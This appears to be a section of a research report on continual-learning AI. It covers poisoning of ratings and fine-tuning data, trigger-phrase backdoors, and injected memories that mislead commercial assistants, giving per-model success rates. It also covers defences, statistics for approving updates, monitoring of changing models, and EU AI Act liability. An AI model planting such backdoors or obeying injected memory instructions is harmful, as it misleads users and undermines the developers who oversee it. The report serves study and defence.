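In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one person with an ordinary account could change a model's answers to everyone else. The attacker could send prompts and rate the replies, but could not write the replies or access the training system. The researchers trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on 200 simulated ratings from the attacker mixed with 1,800 from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They then questioned the model without the attacker's prompts.

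In multiple-choice tests, the model chose a false description of an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5% before training. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer that checked only such scores would not have noticed the attack.

Results were mixed on open questions, which are closer to normal use. The model included a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers to programming questions, but when asked openly about the animal or the news, it mostly went back to its earlier answers. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings in one run, only 16% of open answers contained the planted claim. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do, such as writing careless code, than to teach it a new fact. The effect was also much weaker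 with a second common training method, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers.

So the attack is more worrying as a way to train bad habits into a model than as a way to insert false facts. The main tests used a model with 7 billion weights and without a commercial provider's filters, so they don't show that the attack would work on a product such as ChatGPT.

### Why honest data may not dilute planted data

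In the test with false news, thousands of honest ratings didn't cancel out a few malicious ones. With 100 planted ratings and 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

Hillel and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients. Let g_plant be the gradient of the error on a planted example and g_honest the gradient on an honest one. After n planted examples and m honest ones, with steps of size η, the error on the planted behaviour has changed by roughly

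−η [n (g_plant · g_plant) + m (g_honest · g_plant)]

The planted examples all push the weights in the same direction. Most honest examples concern other subjects, so the product of their gradients with g_plant is close to zero, and adding more of them does little to weaken the attack. Honest data would cancel it only if enough of that data covered the same subject and pushed the weights the other way.

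Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. The researchers came from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase.

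A hundred planted documents were too few to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted text was 0.00016% of the training data. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

The team also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to learning from customers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

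All of these experiments assumed that the attacker could get text into the training data. In its write-up, Anthropic says this access has always been the attacker's main difficulty. But if a service trains on what its users send, an attacker may need only a user account. Anthropic also argues that defenders have an advantage, because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen what to plant. Nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team did not test whether backdoors from the original training survive the safety training that follows. More training on clean data slowly weakened one kind of backdoor.

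### Planted memories in commercial assistants

An attack on memory doesn't require access to training. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document, such as a web page or a report, that the user later gives to an assistant. The attacker never sees the memory and takes no part in later conversations. The attack works only if the assistant saves a false note about the user, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it.

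The researchers tested six leading models of spring 2026 on 700 pairs, each with a document and a false note. Some notes were about the user's preferences or beliefs, and others were about how an agent should carry out tasks. The last column below covers only cases where the note was already in the model's context and the new task was related to the note.

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false instruction for tasks | Acted on the instruction |
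|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

In these tests the model itself selected what to save. The rates were lower for all six when a separate program managed the memory, though they still reached 86% for DeepSeek.

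The false notes had an effect mainly when the user returned to the same subject. The memory system retrieved them for 90% to 98% of related questions and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. With related questions, the attack succeeded across all three stages 41% to 74% of the time for preferences and beliefs and 3% to 66% of the time for agents' tasks, depending on the model. With unrelated questions, it succeeded at most 5% of the time. A false note about card fees could therefore go unnoticed until someone asked about those fees.

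The team also tried 25 attacks on the public version of each of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. These attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the figures show that such attacks carry over to real products, but not how often a typical one would succeed. Most of the developers have since released newer models, which may be more resistant.

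Businesses are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, including some in health and finance. The links were attached to buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI, but they also contained an instruction for the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses seeking promotion, and free tools made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and reports that some earlier tricks no longer work on its own assistant, Copilot.

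### What learning adds to the risk

Supporters of learning in use can reply that outsiders can steer frozen models too. Hidden instructions in a letter can mislead a frozen model while it reads the letter, an attack known as prompt injection. A false page in the bank's document store can mislead every clerk whose search finds it. Freezing also does not protect against documents planted in the original training data, and it would keep any backdoor in place until the next release.

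A bank with a frozen model must still guard its prompts and documents, but learning makes the effects of an attacker's text last longer and spread further. If the model has no memory, the attacker has to get the text in front of it again in each new conversation. But a note the model saves from an attacker's letter keeps working after the letter has gone, and by then a clerk may not connect a wrong answer with a letter from last month. Changes to shared weights can reach people who never saw the letter, even people whose bank never received it. Learning from ratings also gives attackers a new route, since they can use ratings to change the model. A false page in a document store can also persist and spread, but the bank can find it and delete it.

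### Limiting each sender's influence

One defence is provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, argues that a system needs such records to detect outside material that an agent has stored as trustworthy. A bank could then accept notes only from clerks, and delete everything from a source that turned out to be hostile. But provenance doesn't show whether a claim is true, and a clerk may in good faith copy a false claim from a letter. According to *SuperLocalMemory*, the hardest attacker to detect is one who behaves well for a long time before planting anything.

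A developer can also limit how many examples it accepts from each account. If an attack needs 100 ratings and the limit is five, the attacker needs 20 accounts. This makes the attack harder and gives the developer more chances to notice a pattern, but it won't stop someone who can easily create accounts. Because the number of planted examples seems to matter more than their share, a filter that lets through 0.1% bad data may not be good enough. A million ratings would still include 1,000 bad ones. Differential privacy, at the setting Google used for VaultGemma, would not stop such an attack either, because 250 planted records could still make an outcome up to e⁵⁰⁰ times as likely.

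Separate stores for each customer limit how far an attack can spread. If an attack's success depends on the number of planted examples, corrupting one bank's adapter takes about as many as corrupting a model that 200 banks share. To corrupt 200 separate adapters, an attacker would need about 200 times as many examples and a way to plant them at each bank. This is a strong argument for letting each customer decide, although separation doesn't protect a bank from attacks in its own account holders' letters.

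The simplest way to protect an assistant's memory is to tell it not to save anything just because an outside document says to. Pulipaka and colleagues combined this instruction with labels that marked outside text as untrusted. Claude and Gemini then saved almost no false notes, but DeepSeek still saved 68% of the false preferences and beliefs. Another set of instructions, which software had refined through repeated tests, cut Kimi's rate from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% when the attacker adapted to those instructions.

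Such instructions work only if the model follows them, so a separate review before anything enters memory may be more reliable. *MemSentry* (2026) proposes a review that scores the risk of each new memory and applies fixed rules that no score can override. For example, a bank could forbid any memory that changes who may approve a payment, however harmless it looks.

### Checking claims before learning them

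A review can also check whether a claim is true. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) tested several such checks on small open models that learned through an adapter from a stream of short claims. In the main tests, 30% of the new claims were lies. Half of the lies contradicted facts the model already knew, and the rest were about invented people.

Some continual-learning methods save effort by learning only what surprises the model. The surprise of a claim with n tokens is

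s = −(1/n) Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability the model gives each token, given the text before it. Suppose a model knows that a new card costs £10 and treats the price as a single token. If it gives "£10" a probability of 0.9, the surprise is about 0.1. A false price with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. The study's rule was to learn anything above 1, so it would skip the truth and learn the lie. Models that used this rule absorbed 99% to 100% of the lies about facts they knew, compared with 89% for a model that picked the same number of claims at random.

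Metales and Grabenheinrich then added three checks. The first was a simulated judge that judged 90% of claims correctly. The second held back any claim that the original model strongly contradicted. The third released a held-back claim if a trusted source confirmed it, and such sources existed for half the claims. The stream also included true updates, which were claims that correctly changed something the model had learned, such as a fee that had risen from £10 to £12.

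| Checks | Lies about known facts believed | New facts learned | True updates learned | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise only | 100% | 77% | 99% | 88% |
| Judge | 18% | 81% | 90% | 93% |
| Judge, contradictions held back | 7% | 60% | 24% | 97% |
| Judge, contradictions held back unless a source agrees | 9% | 72% | 62% | 94% |

Holding back contradictions stopped more lies but also blocked about three quarters of the true updates, because they contradict the model's existing knowledge too. Accepting contradictions from trusted sources let many of the updates through, but the model then kept 94% of its old facts instead of 97%, since changing one fact can disturb others.

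Real judges were more cautious than the simulated one. In a test where a trusted source covered half of the invented people, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash approved about 1% of the lies but also rejected about half of the true claims, nearly all of them unsourced. With Gemini as the judge, the model learned 51% of the new facts, compared with 86% under a perfect judge. Two smaller judges rejected most true updates even when given a source that the prompt described as correct.

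Testing the model afterwards for damage to unrelated knowledge didn't filter out the lies, because a lie about one fact barely affects the others. With a judge that was right 70% of the time, the test left the share of lies among learned claims at about 15%. It also reduced the share of new facts learned from 67% to 40%.

The check against sources also gave attackers a new target. When they planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, the model accepted 29% of those lies instead of 8%. It then learned 65 lies per 1,000 claims, more than the 41 it learned with the judge alone. The check therefore needs a trusted source that the person making the claim can't edit.

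These models had at most 3 billion weights and learned only single facts, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems or to instructions and habits. The problem with unsourced claims is harder to avoid, because neither a judge nor the model's own knowledge can determine whether they are true. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest waiting until several independent sources, not counting copies of the same report, confirm such a claim, but they haven't tested this.

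The bank could easily check a clerk's correction against the official price list, but if the list already has the answer, the assistant could look it up there. Learning from clerks is most useful for things that no document records, and these checks are least reliable for such claims.

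## Whether testing can keep up with a changing model

Filters and source checks will miss some bad lessons, so a developer also has to test the model after it learns from customer data. A system that changes every day needs hundreds of these tests a year. Small errors in the tests can add up and leave customers with a much worse model than the one they first accepted.

### How passing updates can add up to a worse model

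No finite test can prove that a new version is exactly as good as the old one. Testers therefore set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss in performance they will accept, and pass the new version if the results rule out a larger one. In the Fibresolve study, the margin was 10 percentage points.

Suppose a hospital's model detects 90% of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer tests each update against the version in use and accepts a loss of up to 2 percentage points. The first update can pass at 88%, and the next, which is compared with the first, can pass at 86%. After ten updates the model may detect only 70% of cases, even if every test correctly measured the difference between two versions. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be nearly as good as the last.

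Tests also make mistakes. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a worthless update and the developer proposes 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Cursor's fastest pace is one proposal every five hours, so 20 proposals take about four days. Comparing every update with the first version would limit bio-creep but would not prevent these chance errors.

### Rules for approving a series of updates

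The FDA's 2019 proposal to let developers make changes agreed in advance did not specify how a developer should decide which updates pass. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, compared several rules in simulations. An update passed a test if it was no more than 5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity, and better on at least one of them. The rules differed in what they compared the update with, and in how strict they were:

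- The first rule compares each update with the original model.
- The second compares it with the model now in use.
- A third compares it with every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals in any stretch of 15 rounds to 0.2.
- A fourth makes the same comparisons but tolerates more bad approvals from a developer that also keeps producing proven improvements.

The last two rules use a method called alpha-investing, which treats the risk of a false approval as a budget. Testing an update at a 1% risk uses one point of the budget. Once the budget is used up, the developer can't test anything else until some points return. Under the third rule, the points used on a test return when that test drops out of the 15-round window. Under the fourth, the developer also gains points by showing that a version is better than the last proven improvement. If the window were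 endless, no points would return under the third rule, and approvals would eventually stop.

The table gives the sensitivity of the model in use at the end of each simulation. Results for the fourth rule were close to those for the third.

| Updates the developer proposed | No updates | Compare with original | Compare with current | Limit errors over time (third rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly getting worse | 78.8% | 77.9% | 71.5% | 77.8% |
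| Improving, then alternately declining and improving | 69.7% | 74.9% | 80.1% | 79.9% |
| Retrained on a growing set of data | 57.4% | 95.8% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Worse on average, but sometimes better as patients changed | 77.3% | Not tested | Not tested | 63.3% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update would lower one measure by 2.5 points and raise the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. Comparing proposals with the current model allowed about nine updates, which together lowered both measures by about 7 points. Comparing them with the original model prevented this decline but worked poorly in the second simulation, because a version that had lost most of its earlier gains could still outscore the weak original. The third rule worked well in both simulations.

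The stricter rules also delay good updates. When every proposal improved both measures by 4%, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under the third rule, 77.1% when proposals were compared with the current model and 79.0% when the developer approved everything. Feng and colleagues add that their third and fourth rules can't limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

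### How many test cases a stricter rule needs

Making each test stricter takes less extra data than one might expect. Suppose the bank wants to rule out a 2-point loss in its assistant's accuracy, and the old and new versions differ in whether they are right on 6% of questions. The number of questions it needs is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 0.06 / 0.02²

where z₁ depends on the risk of a false approval and z₂ on the chance of passing a version that is just as good as the old one. If that chance is 80%, a 5% risk of false approval takes about 930 questions. Cutting the risk to 0.25%, which keeps the total risk over 20 proposals below 5%, takes about 2,000. Even 1,000 proposals would need only about 3,400 questions each.

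Finding out the right answers is harder. The guarantees from Feng and colleagues depend on fresh cases, collected after the developer has settled on the version to test. A bank that produces 1,000 drafts a week would need two weeks of drafts for each update at the 0.25% level, and an expert would have to check them all. More customers would speed up collecting the drafts but not checking them.

### When patients change, or the system changes them

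The table's last row shows a more serious weakness. The guarantees depend on the ranking of the versions staying about the same. In that simulation, the ranking kept changing. Updates that were worse on average were approved at moments when they looked better, so the hospital did worse than it would have with no updates.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a way to handle such changes. The software averages the predictions of all versions, giving more weight to those with better recent records. It can also abstain and leave the case to a doctor, which carries a fixed penalty. If patients change only gradually, the average penalty from errors and abstentions can't exceed the penalty for abstaining plus a margin. For example, if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for abstaining, and the margin is 0.02,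 the average penalty is at most 0.12.

A system that always abstained would incur a penalty of 0.10, so a system can meet this guarantee without giving any useful answers. The guarantee also covers only the average, so performance could still be poor in a given month. In simulations and tests on real data, however, the method adapted sensibly, abstaining more when performance often dropped and approving updates quickly when conditions were stable.

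Both methods need correct answers for comparison, and a system's own advice can change those answers. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test that predicts cancer. Its results affect what doctors and patients do next, so nobody may learn what would have happened without the test.

This can also bias the comparison between two versions. Suppose 100 patients will develop sepsis unless someone treats them early. The version in use flags 80 of them, and early treatment prevents sepsis in half of those 80. The records then show 60 sepsis cases, 40 that this version flagged and 20 that it missed. A new version runs in the background, where no one sees its predictions, and flags the 20 missed patients and 60 of the other 80.

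| | Would have flagged, out of 100 at risk | Flagged among the 60 recorded cases | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version in use | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| New version | 80 | 50 | 83% |

The versions are equally good, but the new one looks much better because the old one has prevented some of the cases it predicted. A related problem is that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so Feng excludes tools that predict a treatment's effect.

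The bank has a milder form of the problem. If a clerk trusts a wrong draft and sends it, the wrong fee will go into the records as correct. The bank could have clerks answer a small random share of letters without seeing a draft, and test new versions on those. A hospital could do the same only if it were ethical to withhold the system's warnings from some patients.

### AEGIS and the sepsis model

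*AEGIS* turns such rules into software and tries them on a model that predicts sepsis. At each round the system retrains the model on a larger set of patients and tests it on the same 4,067 patients, who never appear in training. It then makes one of four decisions about the new version, checking the conditions in this order:

1. It rejects the version if sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. It sends the version for clinical review if sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or performance has fallen too far below that of the first approved model. For sensitivity, the tolerance is 0.015.
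3. It gives conditional approval, with closer monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have changed, or if there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
4. Otherwise, it approves the version.

A separate alarm sounds if the model already in use does badly on newly arrived patients, or if more than 90% of the monitored inputs have changed. A hospital can therefore get approval for a new version and a warning about the old one at the same time. If the system rejects the new version and sounds the alarm, the hospital has no safe model to switch to.

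| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Inputs that changed | Decision on the new version | Alarm about the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First model | 0.723 | 0% | Approved | No |
| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 41% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Patients from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted measurements | 0.697 | 100% | Approved | Yes |
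| 9 | Patients from the first hospital | 0.824 | 3% | Approved | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with false labels and added noise | 0.428 | 100% | Rejected | Yes |

Rounds 1 to 5 used ordinary patients from the first hospital, and all ended in approval. Version 7 went to review because its sensitivity was 0.021 below the first model's. Version 8's sensitivity was 0.697, which is 0.026 below the first model's 0.723, yet the system approved it. Under the rules in the methods section, it should have gone to review too.

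In its discussion section, *AEGIS* attributes the approval to a "gold-standard deferral" linked to the alarm. The main text doesn't define this term, but the software seems to have skipped the comparison with the first model because the alarm had sounded. *AEGIS* argues that trouble with the old model strengthens the case for replacing it, which would be true if the replacement handled the distorted records better. But the sensitivity of 0.697 was measured on the usual test patients, and the new model can't have learned much from 100 distorted records among nearly 21,000. A hospital would probably want a person to decide whether to approve the replacement.

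The two versions also differed only slightly. If sepsis was as common among the test patients as in the first training set, about 357 of them had it, and version 8 missed only about two more cases than version 7. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the test patients, only 59% of the samples led to the same decision on version 7. Both versions ranked patients by risk about as well as the first model did but flagged fewer of them, which lowered sensitivity and raised specificity from 0.933 to about 0.95. Changing the alert threshold might have corrected this without retraining.

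The researchers engineered rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so these rounds show whether the software follows its rules, not how well it would detect trouble in a real hospital. In a better test of the part that looks for changed inputs, they drew batches of real patients from the two hospitals and checked whether the software flagged those from the second. At the threshold for conditional approval, it flagged none of the batches of 100 patients, 11% of the batches of 200 and all of the batches of 500, with no false positives. No batch reached the 90% threshold for the alarm. A small hospital might therefore wait a long time before the software detected a change in its patients.

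This detector checks only inputs. If doctors adopted a new definition of sepsis, patients' temperatures and blood tests would look the same as before, but some of the correct answers would change. The system might still detect a drop in the model's accuracy, though only after someone had labelled new cases under the new definition.

### Bio-creep on real brain scans

*AEGIS* includes a second trial, in which a model outlined brain tumours on scans. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model's outlines match the experts'. The seventh version scored 0.742, and the next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698.

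The system rejected all five versions because its rule for scans allowed no loss from the last approved version. The researchers then calculated what would have happened with a tolerance of 0.019. If every version were compared with the same score of 0.742, only the first would pass. If each approved version became the new standard, all five would pass, and bio-creep would lower the score on real scans by 0.044, although no single step would lower it by more than 0.019.

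Rejecting them may still have been the wrong decision for some patients. All the test scans came from patients who had already been treated, while the later training data came from patients who had not yet had surgery. On scans taken before surgery, scores rose from 0.892 for the seventh version to 0.931 for the eleventh. A fixed test set prevents gradual decline on the patients it represents, but it does not measure improvement on other patients.

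### Testing paths instead of snapshots

Sepsis and tumour models each do one job, so a developer can repeat the whole test after every update. A developer can't do this for a general-purpose assistant that learns separately about each user, because a million users would soon have a million different versions. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that evaluators study the paths along which a system can change.

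Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of simulated conversations, some ordinary and some hostile. At intervals they would switch learning off, so that the copies couldn't learn from the tests, and measure what each copy could do and how it tended to behave. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often. Evaluators would also use the results to train a monitor, a program that uses a system's current state and upcoming inputs to predict how its behaviour will change. After release, the monitor could warn the developer that a particular copy was likely to go wrong.

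The first obstacle is that small differences may grow. Suppose two copies start a distance d₀ apart, by some measure of behaviour, and each session multiplies the distance by λ. After n sessions it is

dₙ = d₀ × λⁿ

After 50 sessions, the distance is about 117 times its starting value if λ = 1.1, and about 0.5% of it if λ = 0.9. With λ = 1.1, the monitor would need an impossibly exact description of each copy to make a long-range forecast, as weather forecasters would. Pacchiardi and colleagues think learning systems could plausibly behave like this, but nobody has measured how often they do.

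A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and its early experience may determine which one it settles into. A simulation that ends in a harmful pattern proves that the problem exists, but even if every simulation ends in a harmless one, there may be a harmful pattern that none of them reached. For example, the service agent that Shao and colleagues tested behaved well for at least 50 conversations before it began giving unreasonable refunds, so a simulation of 40 would have missed the fault.

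Evaluators can still estimate how common bad paths are. If 1,000 random simulated paths all turn out well, the true share of bad ones is probably below 0.3%. Among a million users, that could mean up to 3,000 bad assistants. The estimate holds only if the simulated users resemble the real ones, and it wouldn't apply to attackers, who look for the paths that the simulations missed.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose that developers choose learning methods that are easier to predict. One option is an update rule that makes copies more alike over time, as in the case where λ is 0.9. Another is to stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable. A developer could also pause or undo learning when the monitor's confidence drops. These proposals are voluntary and have not been tested in experiments. They could make a product less attractive, since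 an assistant that becomes more like everyone else's is less personal.

### Setting limits before the model changes

A developer could also prove in advance that no permitted update will do a particular kind of damage. Such a proof would avoid the problem of repeated testing, in which each new update brings another chance of a false approval.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for a range for each weight, so that the model's accuracy on an existing task can't fall below a chosen floor while every weight stays within its range. Training on a new task can then use any data and any method. If training pushes a weight out of its range, the software moves the weight back to the edge.

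To find such ranges, the software calculates the worst case for each answer. Suppose a simple filter multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2 and blocks a message if the result is above 5. If the weight can vary from 1.9 to 2.1, the result stays between 5.7 and 6.3, so the message remains blocked. If the weight can vary from 1.5 to 2.5, the result could be as low as 4.5, so the software counts the answer as a possible mistake. Adding up these worst cases over many examples gives the lowest accuracy any permitted update could cause.

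The floor applies to average accuracy on cases like the test cases, with a stated level of confidence. With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the developer has to allow about 1.2 percentage points for chance. Individual answers can still change from right to wrong as long as the average stays above the floor. The method doesn't guarantee how well the model will learn the new task, or how it will behave in ways the developer didn't specify. The floor may also no longer hold if the cases change.

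The experiments were small, using a simple network that recognised handwritten digits, the last part of an image classifier, and a single layer of weights that sorted text using the fixed output of a language model. The calculated ranges become too pessimistic as a network gets deeper, so its early layers may have almost no freedom to change. Safe ranges may also leave little room to learn. In one digit experiment, the model reached only 20% accuracy on the next task. Using some data from that task to choose which weights to leave free raised average accuracy to 73%, though results varied widely between runs.

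Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, work with far larger models but guarantee something different. Developers often release a model in a compressed form that stores each weight as one of 16 values on a scale. Suppose neighbouring values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Any number between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, so a weight can move within that interval, or cell, without changing the stored file. The method writes new knowledge only into this space. The weight in use is

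w = ŵ + M tanh(u)

where ŵ is the stored value, M limits the movement and u is the number that training adjusts. Because tanh(u) always lies between −1 and 1, training can't move the weight further than M.

Rounding the updated weights therefore recovers the released file exactly. The developer can also keep the update in a separate file and subtract it to remove it. Liu and colleagues checked the rounding on as many as 24 billion weights in a single model. They report that one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell in each of two long series of updates. When they periodically rounded the updated weights to make a new base file, every weight stayed in its cell, but each new base file was a new release.

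None of this limits how the updated model behaves, and Liu and colleagues state that the original release's test results do not carry over to it. In one failed run, every weight was inside its cell, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2 million, compared with below 30 for a working version. Over a series of six successful updates, scores on four standard tests fell by between 3.0 and 13.7 points. In a run on an 8-billion-weight model, the system kept at least 94% of what it had first learned from each earlier set of facts, but its score on newly taught facts fell from 0.761 to 0.376.

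| | *Provably Safe Model Updates* | *In-Cell Learning* |
|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | Average accuracy on a stated task stays above a floor, with a chosen level of confidence | The original file is recoverable, the update is removable and each weight's movement has a limit |
| Scale | Small image networks and single layers added to language models | Up to 24 billion weights |
| What it doesn't guarantee | Success on the new task, individual answers or unspecified behaviour | Any level of accuracy or safety in the updated model |

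A bank could use the second method to be sure of restoring its tested model after a bad update. It would still have to notice that the update was bad. The first method could prevent some bad updates, but nobody has shown that it works for all the weights of a large language model.

### A trial that could settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from a trial with real customers. A developer could randomly assign half of them to a model updated daily and half to one updated quarterly, with both learning from the same data. Independent experts would then judge a random sample of answers to fresh cases without knowing which model wrote them. Some of the correct answers they compare these against would have to come from people who hadn't seen the system's advice.

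Frequent updates would pass if, after a year, the daily model had made no more serious mistakes than the quarterly one and had corrected known faults sooner. The developer should decide beforehand how large a difference in mistakes to tolerate. It should also compare the final daily version with the first one, because small declines between versions can add up, a problem known as bio-creep. Results should be reported for separate groups of users, since an average can hide harm to a few of them. To show with 95% confidence that a serious failure occurs in fewer than one answer in 10,000, the experts would need about 30,000 answers with no such failure.

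The trial should also measure how long faults last. A developer that updates its model every five hours releases about 1,750 versions a year. If 5% of them (about 88) are bad, and each is replaced by a good version at the next release, customers spend about 5% of the year with a bad model. But each update usually starts from the previous weights, so a fault may persist through many releases. To measure this, the developer could secretly insert harmless but detectable faults, then record how many its tests catch and how quickly it removes the ones they miss.

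If a system learns separately for each user, its developer would also need to test how well the monitor predicts which assistants will become unsafe. The developer would record the monitor's predictions for a random sample of consenting users, and evaluators would later check how those users' assistants had changed. If the predictions are well calibrated, about one in ten of the assistants given a 10% chance of becoming unsafe will have become unsafe. The warnings would also have to come early enough for someone to pause learning or restore an earlier version of the assistant's memory.

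## Who controls the inputs and who answers for changed behaviour

A developer tests a system on certain kinds of data, and the results may not hold for others. Suppose the bank's assistant gets 95% of drafts right when account holders' letters are typed and 70% when they are handwritten and scanned. If scans grow to half the letters, overall accuracy falls to 82.5%. The developer may get the blame even though its model hasn't changed, so the developer wants a say in what the bank sends. It has another reason to want this if the system also learns from the scans, because the bank's data will affect later answers too.

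The bank wants to control the inputs because it bears the consequences of a wrong reply, and its staff know which price list is current and which folders hold old drafts. Neither side controls all of them, because account holders write whatever they like. Laws and contracts therefore have to settle who checks the data and who pays when learning from it goes wrong.

### A fair model that becomes unfair

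*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a case in which three parties share control. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry and sells it as a specialised tool. An insurance agent uses the tool, which learns from that use and starts to discriminate illegally, though the agent never intended this.

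The essay doesn't explain how the tool goes wrong, but a simple feedback loop could be the cause. Suppose the agent sells health insurance in two districts, and 5% of applicants in each fail to mention an earlier illness. The tool happens to flag 20% of applicants in the first district for a medical check and 10% in the second. The agent checks only those people, so the records show an undeclared illness for 1% of all applicants in the first district and 0.5% in the second. A tool that learns from these records will rate the first district as twice as risky, flag more people there and suggest higher premiums. If most people in that district belong to an ethnic minority, the tool puts them at a disadvantage because it flagged more of them earlier.

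Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, finds no easy answer to who should be liable. The agent's use caused the change, but the agent is much less able than the developer to spot or prevent such a risk. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the tool learns. The software company chose to adapt a general model to an industry with its own risks and rules. AI labs are an obvious target for regulation today because they usually have both the knowledge of their models and control over them, but if models learned in use, different parties would hold them.

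### Input data and feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include tools that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance, and tools that judge whether a person is creditworthy. An assistant that only quotes card fees is probably not high-risk.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk duties, so they don't apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education and essential services, including the insurance tool, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the expected year of full effect.

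Modulos, which sells software for AI governance, adds that systems on the market before those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification", a term that can cover retraining. A system that keeps learning might therefore lose its exemption without anyone redesigning it.

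The Act calls a company that markets an AI system under its own name the provider, and an organisation that uses the system in its work the deployer. In the insurance example, the software company is the provider of the tool and the agent's firm is the deployer. The developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls that data. The agent's firm can choose which records to connect to the tool, but it can't make applicants tell the truth. The firm must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the tool. Financial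 institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already bind them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider of a high-risk system that learns in service must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The software company could have agents check a small random sample of applicants in both districts and let the tool learn only from those checks. The records would then show about 5% in each district.

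These duties overlap when a system learns from the data it receives. The Act defines input data as the data from which a system produces an output, and training data as the data used to set its adjustable parameters. An applicant's record can be both, in which case the agent's firm would answer for its relevance as input and the software company for its quality as training data. The definitions don't settle disagreements between the firm and the software company about a record, so the provider would do well to cover these in its instructions.

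### When a learned change requires a new assessment

Before a provider sells a high-risk system, it must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

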